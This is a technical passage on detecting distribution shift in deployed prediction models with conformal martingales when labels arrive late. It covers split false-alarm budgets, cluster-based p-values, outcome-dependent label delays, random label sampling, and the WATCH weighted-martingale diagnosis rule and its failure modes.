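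With the same ratio, the label-conditional martingale reached about 10¹⁰. It rose mainly over the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The label martingale, which scored each digit by the average ratio of its images, ended higher than the old record, so the product of the two martingales was around 10²⁸ or more. When Vovk replaced the ratio in the label-conditional test with a score based only on the distance to the nearest image of the same digit, the product reached 5.16 × 10⁴³.

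These figures slightly overstate the method's performance. Vovk acknowledges that he chose the betting parameters because they had worked reasonably well on this dataset. He also started both random number generators from the same seed, which violates a condition of the theorem, though he considers the effect small. Neither choice could explain a 10²⁵-fold improvement over the old martingale. However, the improvement was measured on a dataset where both components produced strong evidence, which won't always be the case.

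When only one component yields evidence, the other tends to lose capital, which reduces the product. The theorem allows a compromise, which is to average S, S′ and their product. Because all the p-values are independent, each of the three is fair to someone who sees both lists, so their average is too. The table compares the three rules at α = 1%.

| The two capitals | Split budget: does either reach 200? | Product, threshold 100 | (S + S′ + S·S′)/3, threshold 100 |
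|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | No alarm | 900, alarm | 320, alarm |
| 400 and 0.02 | Alarm | 8, no alarm | 136, alarm |

### Replacing the label by a cluster of inputs

Vovk's two p-values both need the label, so neither can give a warning before the label arrives. But he remarks at the end of his note that the method works unchanged if any function of the observation with finitely many values replaces the label. His example is a feature such as a person's sex. Although Vovk does not discuss late labels, this makes his theorem useful for them, because a function of the input alone is known as soon as the input arrives.

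Before deployment, the team divides the possible inputs into a fixed number of clusters. When an input arrives, the team computes a cluster p-value from its cluster. When the label arrives, the team scores the input-label pair, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks it among the earlier pairs from the same cluster to get a within-cluster p-value. If the pairs are exchangeable, then by the theorem all these p-values are independent and uniform.

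Suppose a hospital uses three age groups as clusters and treats older groups as stranger. A new patient is the tenth so far and belongs to the old group, which now has three patients; the middle-aged group has four and the young group three. No group is stranger than the old group, and its three patients tie, so with u = 0.6 the cluster p-value is 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.18. The model gives the new patient a 15% risk of sepsis. Two weeks later, the hospital learns that the patient developed sepsis, so the error is 0.85. The errors for the two earlier old patients were 0.05 and 0.20. The new error is the largest of the three, so with u = 0.39 the within-cluster p-value is 0.39 × 1/3 = 0.13. This ranking excludes patients who arrived during the two weeks.

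The next table continues the example with a delay of two patients. Both tests use the linear bet with ε = −1, which multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p.

| Patient arriving | Cluster p-value | Label arriving | Within-cluster p-value | Cluster capital | Within-cluster capital | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | – | – | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.60 | – | – | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
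| 3 | 0.35 | Patient 1 | 0.13 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.10 | Patient 2 | 0.70 | 1.91 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | Patient 3 | 0.20 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 3.41 |

Late labels don't break the false-alarm guarantee because independent p-values stay independent in whatever fixed order we learn them. When the label of patient 1 arrives, we already know the cluster p-values of patients 2 and 3, but they contain no information about the within-cluster p-value of patient 1. For the same reason, the bettors may look at each other's results here, which the split design does not allow.

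#### What the clusters miss

The early part of the test only detects changes in how common the clusters are. If the old patients' average age rises from 70 to 85 but their share stays at 30%, the cluster p-values stay uniform. Once the labels arrive, the within-cluster capital may grow because the model makes larger errors for 85-year-olds. That growth would look like a concept shift, although the risk at each age has not changed. If the errors do not change either, neither part of the test detects the shift. A hospital that cares about such shifts can also run an ordinary input-only martingale, with a threshold of 200 for both that martingale and the product.

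Coarse clusters also weaken the evidence from shifts that are still detectable. Suppose an input score is normally distributed, the clusters are bands of that score with equal shares of the old inputs, and the mean score rises by one standard deviation. For a bettor who knows this shift, two bands keep about 51% of the evidence per input (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), four keep 75% and ten keep 89%.

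Using far more clusters creates a different problem, because each one contains few patients. With 1,000 earlier patients in 100 clusters, each new pair is compared with only about ten others. The first patient in a cluster has nobody to be compared with, so the within-cluster p-value is just the random number u. About ten clusters seems a sensible start for a reference set of this size, though nobody appears to have tested the choice on real data.

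### What the bettor is allowed to know

Whether a bet is fair depends on what the bettor knows. A filtration is the growing record of what is known at each time, and *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) studies what happens when two tests rely on different filtrations. A conformal martingale is a fair bet for someone who sees only the p-values, but generally not for someone who also sees the data behind them.

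In their example, the data are independent zeros and ones, with a 30% chance of a one, so there is no shift. Someone watches the raw data and stops a conformal martingale at the first run of five zeros. Over 10,000 runs of the experiment, the capital at that moment averaged 1.39, when fair capital would average at most 1. The zeros that trigger the stop also push the p-values to one side, so this person tends to stop when the capital is high.

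Threshold alarms don't have this problem. Whether the capital *ever* reaches 200 does not depend on when somebody looks at it, so the 0.5% bound holds however much extra information the observer has. A hospital can therefore study its patient records while the monitor runs, as long as the bets use only the p-values. But if it looks up the capital because it noticed some odd patients, it can't report that day's value of 15 as if it had chosen the moment without looking at the data.

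The same issue rules out averaging the two capitals of the split design and raising an alarm when the average reaches 100. This alarm would never come later than the split alarm, since the average is at least 100 whenever one capital reaches 200. But the input capital is fair given the input p-values and the labelled capital is fair given the labelled ones, and their average need not be fair given both. The average can reach 100 only if at least one capital does, so the union bound still applies, but it only limits the chance of a false alarm to 2%.

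Choe and Ramdas repair the average by shrinking each capital before combining them. If M is the highest value a capital has reached so far, they replace it by

A(M) = (M − 1 − ln M) / (ln M)².

This adjusted value remains fair evidence whatever else the observer knows. In the example with the zeros, it averaged 0.60 at the stopping time. It depends on the highest capital so far, so it never falls, and evidence from a brief shift is not lost when the stream returns to normal.

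Adjusting the capitals delays an alarm considerably, because it shrinks a capital of 200 to 6.9. If one of two tests contributes little, the other's capital must reach about 19,500 to bring the average of the adjusted capitals to 100, compared with 200 in the split design. If capital grows by a factor of 1.4 per input, that takes about 14 more inputs. Adjusting makes more sense for a team that wants to publish a running measure of the evidence than for one that only needs to know when to act.

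Choe and Ramdas also apply their method to late outcomes, comparing two weather forecasters who predict several days ahead. When one outcome is still missing at the time of the next forecast, they keep separate capitals for odd and even days, then adjust and average them. Longer delays need more capitals. A conformal martingale with a fixed delay does not need separate capitals, because it tests exchangeability, and under that hypothesis the missing labels do not affect the p-values already known. The forecaster comparison tests a hypothesis about expected scores given what each forecaster knew at the time, and the outcomes in between can affect those expected scores.

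### When failures are reported first

The false-alarm guarantee also holds when delays are random rather than fixed, as long as they are independent of the inputs and the outcomes. The labels then arrive in a shuffled order, but exchangeable pairs remain exchangeable after this shuffling, so the team can rank each pair among those whose labels came earlier.

Bad outcomes often get their labels first. Suppose a bank has 1,000 old transactions with complete labels, of which 20 were frauds, and the model makes larger errors on frauds than on legitimate payments. After deployment, customers report frauds within days, but the bank waits two months before it counts a payment as legitimate, so for the first two months every labelled transaction is a fraud. Each fraud ranks among the highest few percent of errors, so a linear bet on small p-values multiplies the capital by almost 1.5 each time. After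 about 14 frauds, the capital passes 200, even though the customers, the fraudsters and the model have not changed.

A delay has a similar effect if it depends on the input, for example if foreign transactions take longer to confirm, or if it changes over time. If the bank hires more investigators and clears its difficult cases sooner, the mix of newly labelled transactions changes and the labelled capital may rise.

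Within-cluster p-values offer some protection when labels arrive at different speeds. Vovk notes that label-conditional p-values remain valid even if the sequence of labels is far from random, and the same holds when clusters replace the labels. Labels may therefore arrive sooner for some clusters than for others, as long as their order within each cluster does not depend on the outcomes. With a split budget, a bank could put foreign transactions in a separate cluster and let their labels arrive late. This does not help if frauds are labelled sooner than legitimate payments in the same cluster.

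The safest remedy is to wait. If every sepsis label arrives within 14 days, the hospital can hold each patient's label until day 14 and then process the patients in their original order. Every label then has the same delay, so it no longer matters which ones came early. For card fraud, this could mean waiting six months, which may be too long to be useful.

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) draw the same distinction for estimates of a model's performance. A delay unrelated to the outcome only makes the estimates late, while a delay that depends on the outcome or on the model biases them. Their correction provisionally counts each unlabelled case using the model's predicted probabilities. In experiments on synthetic streams and four real datasets, this recovered the recall (the share of actual cases that the model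 finds) in some real settings, but only partly corrected precision, specificity and the F₁ score.

Such provisional labels are no substitute for real ones in a test for concept shift, because they depend only on the input.

### Labelling a random sample

A team that can pay for some labels does not have to wait for the slowest ones. When an input arrives, the team can toss a biased coin to decide whether to have that case reviewed at once. The toss does not depend on the case's outcome, so the sampled pairs are exchangeable if all the pairs are. The labelled martingale then bets only on the sampled cases and leaves its capital unchanged for the rest. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, use the same rule in a different betting test, betting zero on any case they decided in advance not to label.

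For the sepsis model, a 5% sample would mean 28 to 38 reviews a day. If the labelled test needs 50 shifted cases and each review takes a day, the alarm would come about three days after the shift, compared with more than two weeks for a hospital that holds all its labels until day 14. Doctors may not be able to diagnose sepsis reliably that early, and a label based on an early diagnosis may differ from the final one.

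The reviews must also come back in an order that does not depend on their results. If doctors quickly return the obvious cases of sepsis and put off the doubtful ones, the problem of early failures returns on a smaller scale. The team should therefore process the reviews in the order it drew the sample, and wait for any that are missing. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) supports this for a related problem, where audits correct an inexpensive score that stands in for an outcome. It proves that late audits add no selection bias if the team draws them with known probabilities, but warns against treating pending audits as if their results were known.

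The sampling probability may depend on the input. For example, a bank might review 20% of large transactions and 2% of small ones. The sampled pairs remain exchangeable if the rule is fixed and the labelled reference set was sampled by the same rule. If the bank instead compares this sample with old data that include large and small transactions at the same rate, large transactions will seem to have become more common.

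A lender's approval policy also works like a sampling rule. If the policy is fixed and based on the application, the approved loans are exchangeable with one another when nothing has changed, so a labelled martingale on them is valid. The martingale gives no information about rejected applicants, and a new approval policy can trigger an alarm.

Many teams will label a sample only after the input-only martingale raises an alarm. This can also be valid, but the labelled test needs a reference set that the input test did not use. Otherwise, a shared reference set that happens to include too few atypical patients could cause both the input alarm and its apparent confirmation.

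### Experiments and recent work

An early experiment with late labels is by Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*. In their setting, data arrive in batches and the labels of each batch come a fixed time later. The system tracks six signals. Two of them use the late labels: a moving average of the model's error, and the size of the gradient of its loss, which grows when the model no longer fits the data. The other four are available at once:

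- how much the model's highest and second-highest predicted probabilities overlap;
- the distance between the distributions of old and new features;
- an autoencoder's reconstruction error;
- the likelihood of the new inputs under a density model fitted to the training data.

For each signal, the system keeps a running average and its standard deviation, and compares their sum with its lowest value so far. A signal indicates drift when the sum exceeds that value by the equivalent of three standard deviations instead of one. The system then takes a vote across the signals and, if the result is drift, retrains the model on the batches that had looked suspicious.

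Xu and Klabjan report that this method consistently outperformed existing drift detectors by a large margin on simulated and real data, which is encouraging for using label-free signals while waiting for labels. But the method was designed to keep the model accurate through well-timed retraining, and it has no bound on false alarms because it repeats a three-standard-deviation rule on six signals for every new batch. Voting is also risky for pure concept shifts. These can affect only the two signals that use labels, so a simple majority vote across all six would miss them, and detecting them depends heavily on how one adapts the vote.

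Dubey and Huo come closest to the split design, although their tests are not conformal martingales. They monitor a service that retrieves documents and uses a language model to return a set of possible answers to each question. When the correct answer becomes known, the monitor bets on whether the set missed it, using the same kind of bet that Podkopaev and Ramdas place on a model's losses. The bet is fair if the miss rate equals an upper limit that Dubey and Huo certify in advance on labelled questions. The monitor also uses separate capital to bet, without labels, on how often a question has no sufficiently similar passage in any document collection. The chance that either test ever raises a false alarm is at most the sum of their error budgets, by the same union bound as above.

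They treat the label-free test as a reason to update the system, not as an alarm, because retrieval can fail while the language model still knows the answer. They evaluated the test that uses answers by replaying stored model scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, with a total false-alarm budget of 5%. It raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift. The guarantee extends to late answers for a system that stays fixed, if the delays are independent of the outcomes and the monitor fixes its bets before each batch of answers arrives. Certification needs a margin, which can hide smaller increases in the miss rate. With 100 labelled questions and a target miss rate of 10%, the certified limit in one experiment was 17.5%, so the monitor would not be expected to react to a rise from 10% to 15%.

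*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines labelled and unlabelled data more tightly. At each step, a model fitted to a small labelled batch predicts the labels of a larger unlabelled batch, and the test bets on those predictions. The test remains valid even if the predictions are poor, but it assumes that part of the distribution is fixed. To test for a change in P(Y given X), it assumes that P(X) has not changed, and to test for a change in the label frequencies, it assumes that P(X given Y) has not changed. A monitor that watches for all kinds of shift cannot make either assumption. The method also assumes that a fresh labelled batch is available at every step, so it does not address late labels.

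*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) is more directly relevant. Lindon and Kallus consider online experiments in which a treatment can change whether a customer buys something, when, and for how much, and therefore the order in which outcomes arrive. They prove that the error of the standard treatment-effect estimate is not a martingale under any filtration. For each group separately, however, the error is a martingale under a filtration that reveals each customer's assignment exactly when that group's outcome would occur. They therefore build a confidence sequence for each group and combine the two with a union bound, which splits the error budget even though the analyst controls who gets which treatment.

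Other research adjusts prediction sets when labels are late, so that they still contain the true label about as often as intended. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this for a widely used updating rule. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a limit on how many pending predictions a system can track. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) includes real delays from a dataset of consumer complaints, where labels for one day's complaints arrive on different days. These methods correct for errors as labels arrive, but they do not test whether the distribution has changed, so they have no false-alarm probability to control.

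None of this work from 2026 gives a guarantee for conformal martingales that take in late labels. Liu and colleagues cite late labels as a reason for monitoring the inputs, but their method does not use the labels when they arrive. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* has one score for covariate shift and another that compares inputs with the same label, but it uses only one of them at a time, depending on the kind of shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) monitors several label-free indicators with fixed thresholds and leaves a version with conformal martingales to future work, partly because it is unclear how to choose the bets for several indicators at once. The theorems behind the split budget and the cluster construction don't depend on the length of the delay, so both remain valid under the conditions above. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly they would detect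 a shift in a stream with real label delays.

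## Can the cause of a shift be identified once inputs and labels are both tested?

Testing the inputs and the labelled pairs separately can give a clue to what has changed, which determines the remedy. After a covariate shift, a hospital's old records still correctly show which patients develop sepsis, so the hospital can keep using them and give more weight to those that resemble its new patients. After a concept shift, some of the old records are misleading, and the hospital needs new labels.

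Prinster and colleagues designed a monitor called WATCH (ICML 2025) to tell these cases apart. One of its two martingales uses only the inputs and scores each by the distance to its nearest neighbour. The other uses labelled pairs and, in regression problems, scores each by the size of the model's error.

1. Both start as ordinary conformal martingales.
2. When the input-only capital reaches a threshold, WATCH freezes the reference set of labelled pairs. A classifier starts learning to tell new inputs from old ones, which gives an estimate of the density ratio.
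3. From then on, the labelled test weights each reference pair by the estimated ratio at its input. WATCH updates the estimate as new inputs arrive.
4. The team gets an alarm only if the labelled capital reaches its own threshold.

A change in the inputs alone therefore leads first to a correction, not an alarm. (A team that also wants to act on input alarms has to split its false-alarm budget between the two tests, as described earlier.)

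Both bettors average five Simple Jumpers, whose sharing fractions J run from 0.0001 to 1. When J = 1, the three accounts hold equal amounts before every bet, so their gains and losses cancel and that Jumper's fifth of the starting capital never changes. The total therefore can't fall below 0.2, which helps with late shifts.

### How the weights work

Let r be the density of the old inputs, q the density of the new ones, and w(x) = q(x)/r(x) their ratio. The weighted conformal p-value replaces the counts in the ordinary formula by sums of weights:

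p = ( Σ{w(xᵢ) : vᵢ > vₙ₊₁} + u · Σ{w(xᵢ) : vᵢ = vₙ₊₁} ) / Σ w(xᵢ),

where i runs from 1 to n + 1. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary p-value.

The weights come from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, who used them for prediction sets. The bag of tiles shows why they are right. Put the n reference pairs and the new pair in a bag, and ask which tile is the new one. If it is tile i, the probability density of the whole arrangement is

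q(xᵢ) · ∏ r(xⱼ) · ∏ P(yₖ given xₖ) = w(xᵢ) · ∏ r(xₖ) · ∏ P(yₖ given xₖ),

where j runs over all tiles except i, and k over all tiles. The two products on the right are the same for every i, so the probability that tile i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ).

This argument holds only if P(Y given X) is the same for old and new pairs and the estimated density ratio is correct, so the null hypothesis of the weighted test combines both conditions. An alarm is evidence that at least one of them is false, but it does not show which. The same is true of a one-off test in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), which compares the weighted old scores with the scores of a small labelled sample from after the shift.

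Estimating the ratio requires only inputs. If η(x) is the classifier's probability that x is new, then, according to *KMM-CP* (2026),

w(x) = (share of old inputs / share of new inputs) · η(x) / (1 − η(x)).

With equal numbers of old and new inputs, an input that the classifier considers 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 4.

#### A small example

Suppose a hospital has nine reference patients, and the share of old patients among its admissions has risen from one third to two thirds (all figures are invented).

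| Age group | Model's errors for the reference patients | Share before | Share now | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Old | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The next patient is old, the model's error is 0.40, and u = 0.5. Two reference errors are larger, so the ordinary p-value is (2 + 0.5)/10 = 0.25. The weighted p-value is

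(2 + 2 + 0.5 × 2) / (6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2) = 5/11 = 0.45.

The error is fairly large for the original mix of patients but ordinary for the new one. In a large reference set where every old patient has a larger error than every young one, the average unweighted p-value would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 after this shift, while the weighted average would stay at 0.50. The weighted p-value still falls when a concept shift makes the model's errors larger than before. If a new strain raised the patient's error to 0.90, the weighted p-value would be at most 2/11, or 0.18.

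Weighting reduces the effective number of reference observations. Tibshirani and colleagues' rule of thumb for this number is (Σw)²/Σw², which here gives 81/13.5 = 6 instead of 9. They also tested the weights on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with prediction sets meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After a simulated covariate shift, unweighted sets contained it 82.2% of the time, and sets weighted by the true ratio contained it 90.8% of the time.

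### The diagnosis rule

Prinster and colleagues diagnose a shift from the combination of alarms, and illustrate this with a sepsis model.

| Input-only test | Labelled test | Diagnosis | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | No shift detected | Patients and their risks are as before |
| Alarm | Silent | Covariate shift that weighting can correct | More young adults, whom the training data cover well |
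| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct | Much older patients than in the training data |
| Silent | Alarm | Concept shift | A new microbial strain that hits children hard |

Weighting can't correct an extreme covariate shift because the reference set has few or no patients like the new ones. If a new patient's share of the total weight is at least the permitted miss rate of the prediction sets, usually 10%, the prediction set has to include every possible label, which makes it useless. WATCH then sets u to 0, which lowers the p-value. In the example, the new patient has 2/11, or 18%, of the weight, so the p-value would be 4/11 = 0.36 instead of 0.45. Setting u to 0 is meant to make the alarm come sooner, but it also means that the labelled test can raise an alarm even when P(Y given X) is unchanged and the density ratio is exact.

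### What the false-alarm guarantee assumes

Ville's inequality applies if the weighted p-values are independent as well as uniform. They are independent only if the order of earlier values doesn't affect the next observation, though the values themselves may. The first four versions of the WATCH paper left out this condition. Prinster and colleagues found the gap with the help of Claude Opus 5, an AI model, and added a counterexample with three coin tosses. The first two coins are fair, and the third copies the second if the first two differ and is fair otherwise. Each of the three p-values is uniform, but when the second is below one half, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A linear bet on small values then earns 8.3% on average, even though the weights are exactly right. Independent observations meet the condition, so the correction does not change the results for a pure covariate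 shift.

The frozen reference set is a bigger problem in practice. WATCH freezes it to save computing time, because computing exact weights would require considering every way of choosing which observations came after the shift. With 100 earlier and 10 later observations, there are 47 trillion ways. But once the set is frozen, all later p-values share its errors, and the theorem covers only the first p-value. To cover the rest, Prinster and colleagues assume that the reference scores match the true distribution exactly, which holds only in the limit of an infinitely large set. The bets of Liu and colleagues include a penalty for this error, but those in WATCH do not. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* also includes a martingale with a frozen set and no proof for repeated bets. That martingale raised false alarms on at most 1% of test streams,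 so the lack of a proof may matter little over a limited period.

Under the null hypothesis, the shift also happens exactly when the weighting starts, but the input-only test takes time to detect a shift. Until it does, shifted pairs join the reference set and the labelled test bets without weights, so the labelled test can raise an alarm before the correction begins.

### The experiments

#### Benign covariate shifts

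Prinster and colleagues simulated benign shifts in a US survey of medical spending, records of bicycle rentals, and measurements of superconducting materials. They trained a neural network on a third of each dataset and used another third as the reference set. They drew shifted inputs from the rest by favouring, for example, younger and better-educated people or colder and windier days. The shift in the medical data came after 500 of 3,000 test observations.

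Averaged over 200 runs, the prediction intervals still contained the true value at least about 90% of the time. In the medical data, the unweighted intervals contained it more often than before the shift, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and the weighted intervals became narrower. This was a favourable test. The shifted inputs came from the same pool as the reference data, so P(Y given X) could not change and the reference set contained plenty of similar inputs.

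#### Corrupted images

A second experiment used small photographs with increased brightness. At the lowest severity, with more than half the images left clean, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. At medium severity, with 40% clean images, the weighted martingale's capital rose but stayed below the threshold. At the highest severity, with 30% clean images, the weighted martingale raised an alarm. Severity and the share of corrupted images increased together, so the experiment does not show which mattered.

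Over all types of corruption, the weighted test raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard one. Part of this advantage may come from the corrupted images that Prinster and colleagues mixed into the weighted test's validation data to improve the density ratio.

#### Concept shifts

To simulate a concept shift, they changed the labels depending on certain inputs, starting 100 observations after deployment. For comparison, they ran Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on how often the prediction intervals missed the true value. The table gives average delays over 200 runs. In the first three columns of delays, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, the average time to a false alarm is set to 20,000 observations.

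| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Risk test | Weighted martingale with Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk test for repeated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the 1% limit, the martingales were three to five times as fast as the risk test. One likely reason is that they use the size of each error, while the risk test only records whether an interval missed. With the weaker guarantee, most of this advantage disappears, and on the bicycle data there is none. Unlike the martingales, the risk tests also establish that intervals miss more often than before.

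Martingales did worse in Podkopaev and Ramdas's own comparison, but they had only 100 reference observations there, whereas WATCH starts with thousands of labelled pairs from before deployment. The weights barely affected the delays, as expected when the inputs do not change.

#### The diagnosis itself

The diagnosis experiment tested three scenarios on the medical data: a benign covariate shift, an extreme covariate shift and a concept shift. The average capitals over 200 runs followed the rule in all three. However, averages do not show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis, and no scenario combined a covariate shift with a concept shift.

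### How the diagnosis can be wrong

#### The input-only test misses a covariate shift

In the example with young and old patients, the input-only test may never detect the shift. If the training data contain many patients of both ages, an old patient is no farther from the nearest neighbour than a young one, so the distribution of distances stays the same when old patients become more common, and WATCH never starts weighting. With a large reference set, the labelled p-values would average 0.33, and the Simple Jumper's capital would pass 100 after about 50 patients. The rule would diagnose a concept shift, although the risk at each age is the same. A second input-only test that scores age directly would prevent this mistake, but the team would have to think of that score in advance.

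#### Both distributions change

If P(X) and P(Y given X) change together, both tests can raise an alarm, and the rule classifies the change as an extreme covariate shift. A lender that relied on this classification during a recession might keep using its old default records, although they now understate the risk at every income.

A label shift can have the same effect. In the earlier flu epidemic, fever became more common and a feverish patient became more likely to have flu. Giving more weight to feverish patients in the old data corrects for the first change but not the second. Choi (2026) points out in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* that a label shift calls for weights that depend on the label instead.

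#### The density ratio is poor

A poor density ratio can have the same effect on the labelled test as a concept shift. Suppose the classifier in the age example estimates the new share of old patients at 90% when it is two thirds. The weighted p-values then average 0.62, and the Simple Jumper's capital passes 100 after roughly 100 patients.

Prinster and colleagues show such a case with artificial data in which no straight line separates the old inputs from the new ones. Logistic regression could not learn the density ratio, and the labelled test raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before. The test raised no alarm when a neural network replaced logistic regression. A classifier can also separate old and new inputs too well. If they hardly overlap, the weights vary wildly or, as with the safety classifiers discussed earlier, stop being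 useful.

Choi's method can check a density ratio before any labels arrive. The team fixes the ratio and chooses important features, such as the share of old patients, with a tolerance for each. The method compares each feature's average among the new inputs with its weighted average among the old ones. It confirms the ratio once confidence intervals that are valid at all times lie within the tolerances. If any chosen feature is out of tolerance, the probability of ever confirming the ratio is at most a level set in advance.

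An interval for a single fixed time needs about 185 patients for a tolerance of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, which would take four to five days at the 36 to 48 new patients a day in Kopanitsa's study. An interval valid at all times takes longer. WATCH keeps updating its ratio, so a team would have to freeze one version before testing it. If that version passes and the labelled test still raises an alarm, a concept shift becomes more likely, provided the chosen features include those that affect the model's errors.

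#### The labelled test misses a concept shift

If a model used to underestimate every patient's costs by $500 and now overestimates them by $500, the size of the error has not changed, and neither test raises an alarm. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, use a different score, based on the ratio between the old and new densities of y given x. They prove that, with the true ratio and enough reference data, any concept shift moves the average p-value away from one half. But estimating this ratio requires labelled data from after the shift, in addition to the pairs under test.

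Their method is a one-off test that uses a separate batch of reference data for every p-value, which keeps the p-values independent. The same approach would solve WATCH's problem with the frozen set, but it uses up data quickly: at 100 reference pairs per p-value, a test that needs 190 observations would take 19,000 reference pairs.

#### The observations depend on each other

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, replayed WATCH on 180 runs of forecasts for electricity, traffic, weather and similar data, without adding artificial shift. Under the null hypothesis, at most 9 runs on average should raise an alarm at a threshold of 20. All 180 raised one, 141 of them before the weighting began.

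Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so the labels of successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation without a shift, this overlap alone increased an ordinary conformal martingale's alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. The inputs of the real streams did shift, but weighting could not help much because, on three of the five streams, the classifier separated old and new inputs almost perfectly, which reduced the effective size of the reference set to about one observation.

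The labelled test typically reached its threshold at step 25 and the input-only test at step 44. A team that applied the rule would often have diagnosed a concept shift at step 30 but an extreme covariate shift at step 80. Han and colleagues chose the input features and other settings themselves, so another configuration of WATCH might do better.

### What late labels change

In the experiments of Prinster and colleagues, each label was available together with its input. When labels are late, the input-only test can raise an alarm before the labels needed to identify the cause arrive. Suppose the sepsis model makes 650 predictions a day and the hospital holds every label until day 14. If the input-only test needs 50 shifted inputs, it raises an alarm within about two hours. The labelled test receives its first shifted pair on day 14. If it needs 116 to 190 pairs, as in the concept-shift experiments,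 it takes another four to seven hours.

The hospital could review a random 5% of cases, or about 33 a day, to identify the cause of the shift sooner. The labelled test would then take about four to six days, plus review time.

The two-week wait helps the diagnosis in some ways. Prinster and colleagues note that a correctable shift can look harmful at first because the classifier has seen too few new inputs. With the wait, the classifier will have seen about 9,000 before the first weighted bet. The input-only test will also have checked 9,000 more inputs, so if it raises no alarm, that is stronger evidence that the inputs have not shifted.

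But the two tests have to refer to the same patients. Suppose a new microbial strain arrives on day 0, and a large retirement home opens near the hospital on day 10. Soon after day 14, the labelled test raises an alarm because of the strain, but the input-only test has already reacted to the older patients admitted since day 10. The rule would wrongly attribute the alarm to an extreme covariate shift. The hospital should instead compare each labelled result with the state of the input-only test on the day the patient was admitted. It should also decide by admission date whether to use weights, so that it still compares a patient admitted on day 9 with the unweighted reference set when the label arrives on day 23.
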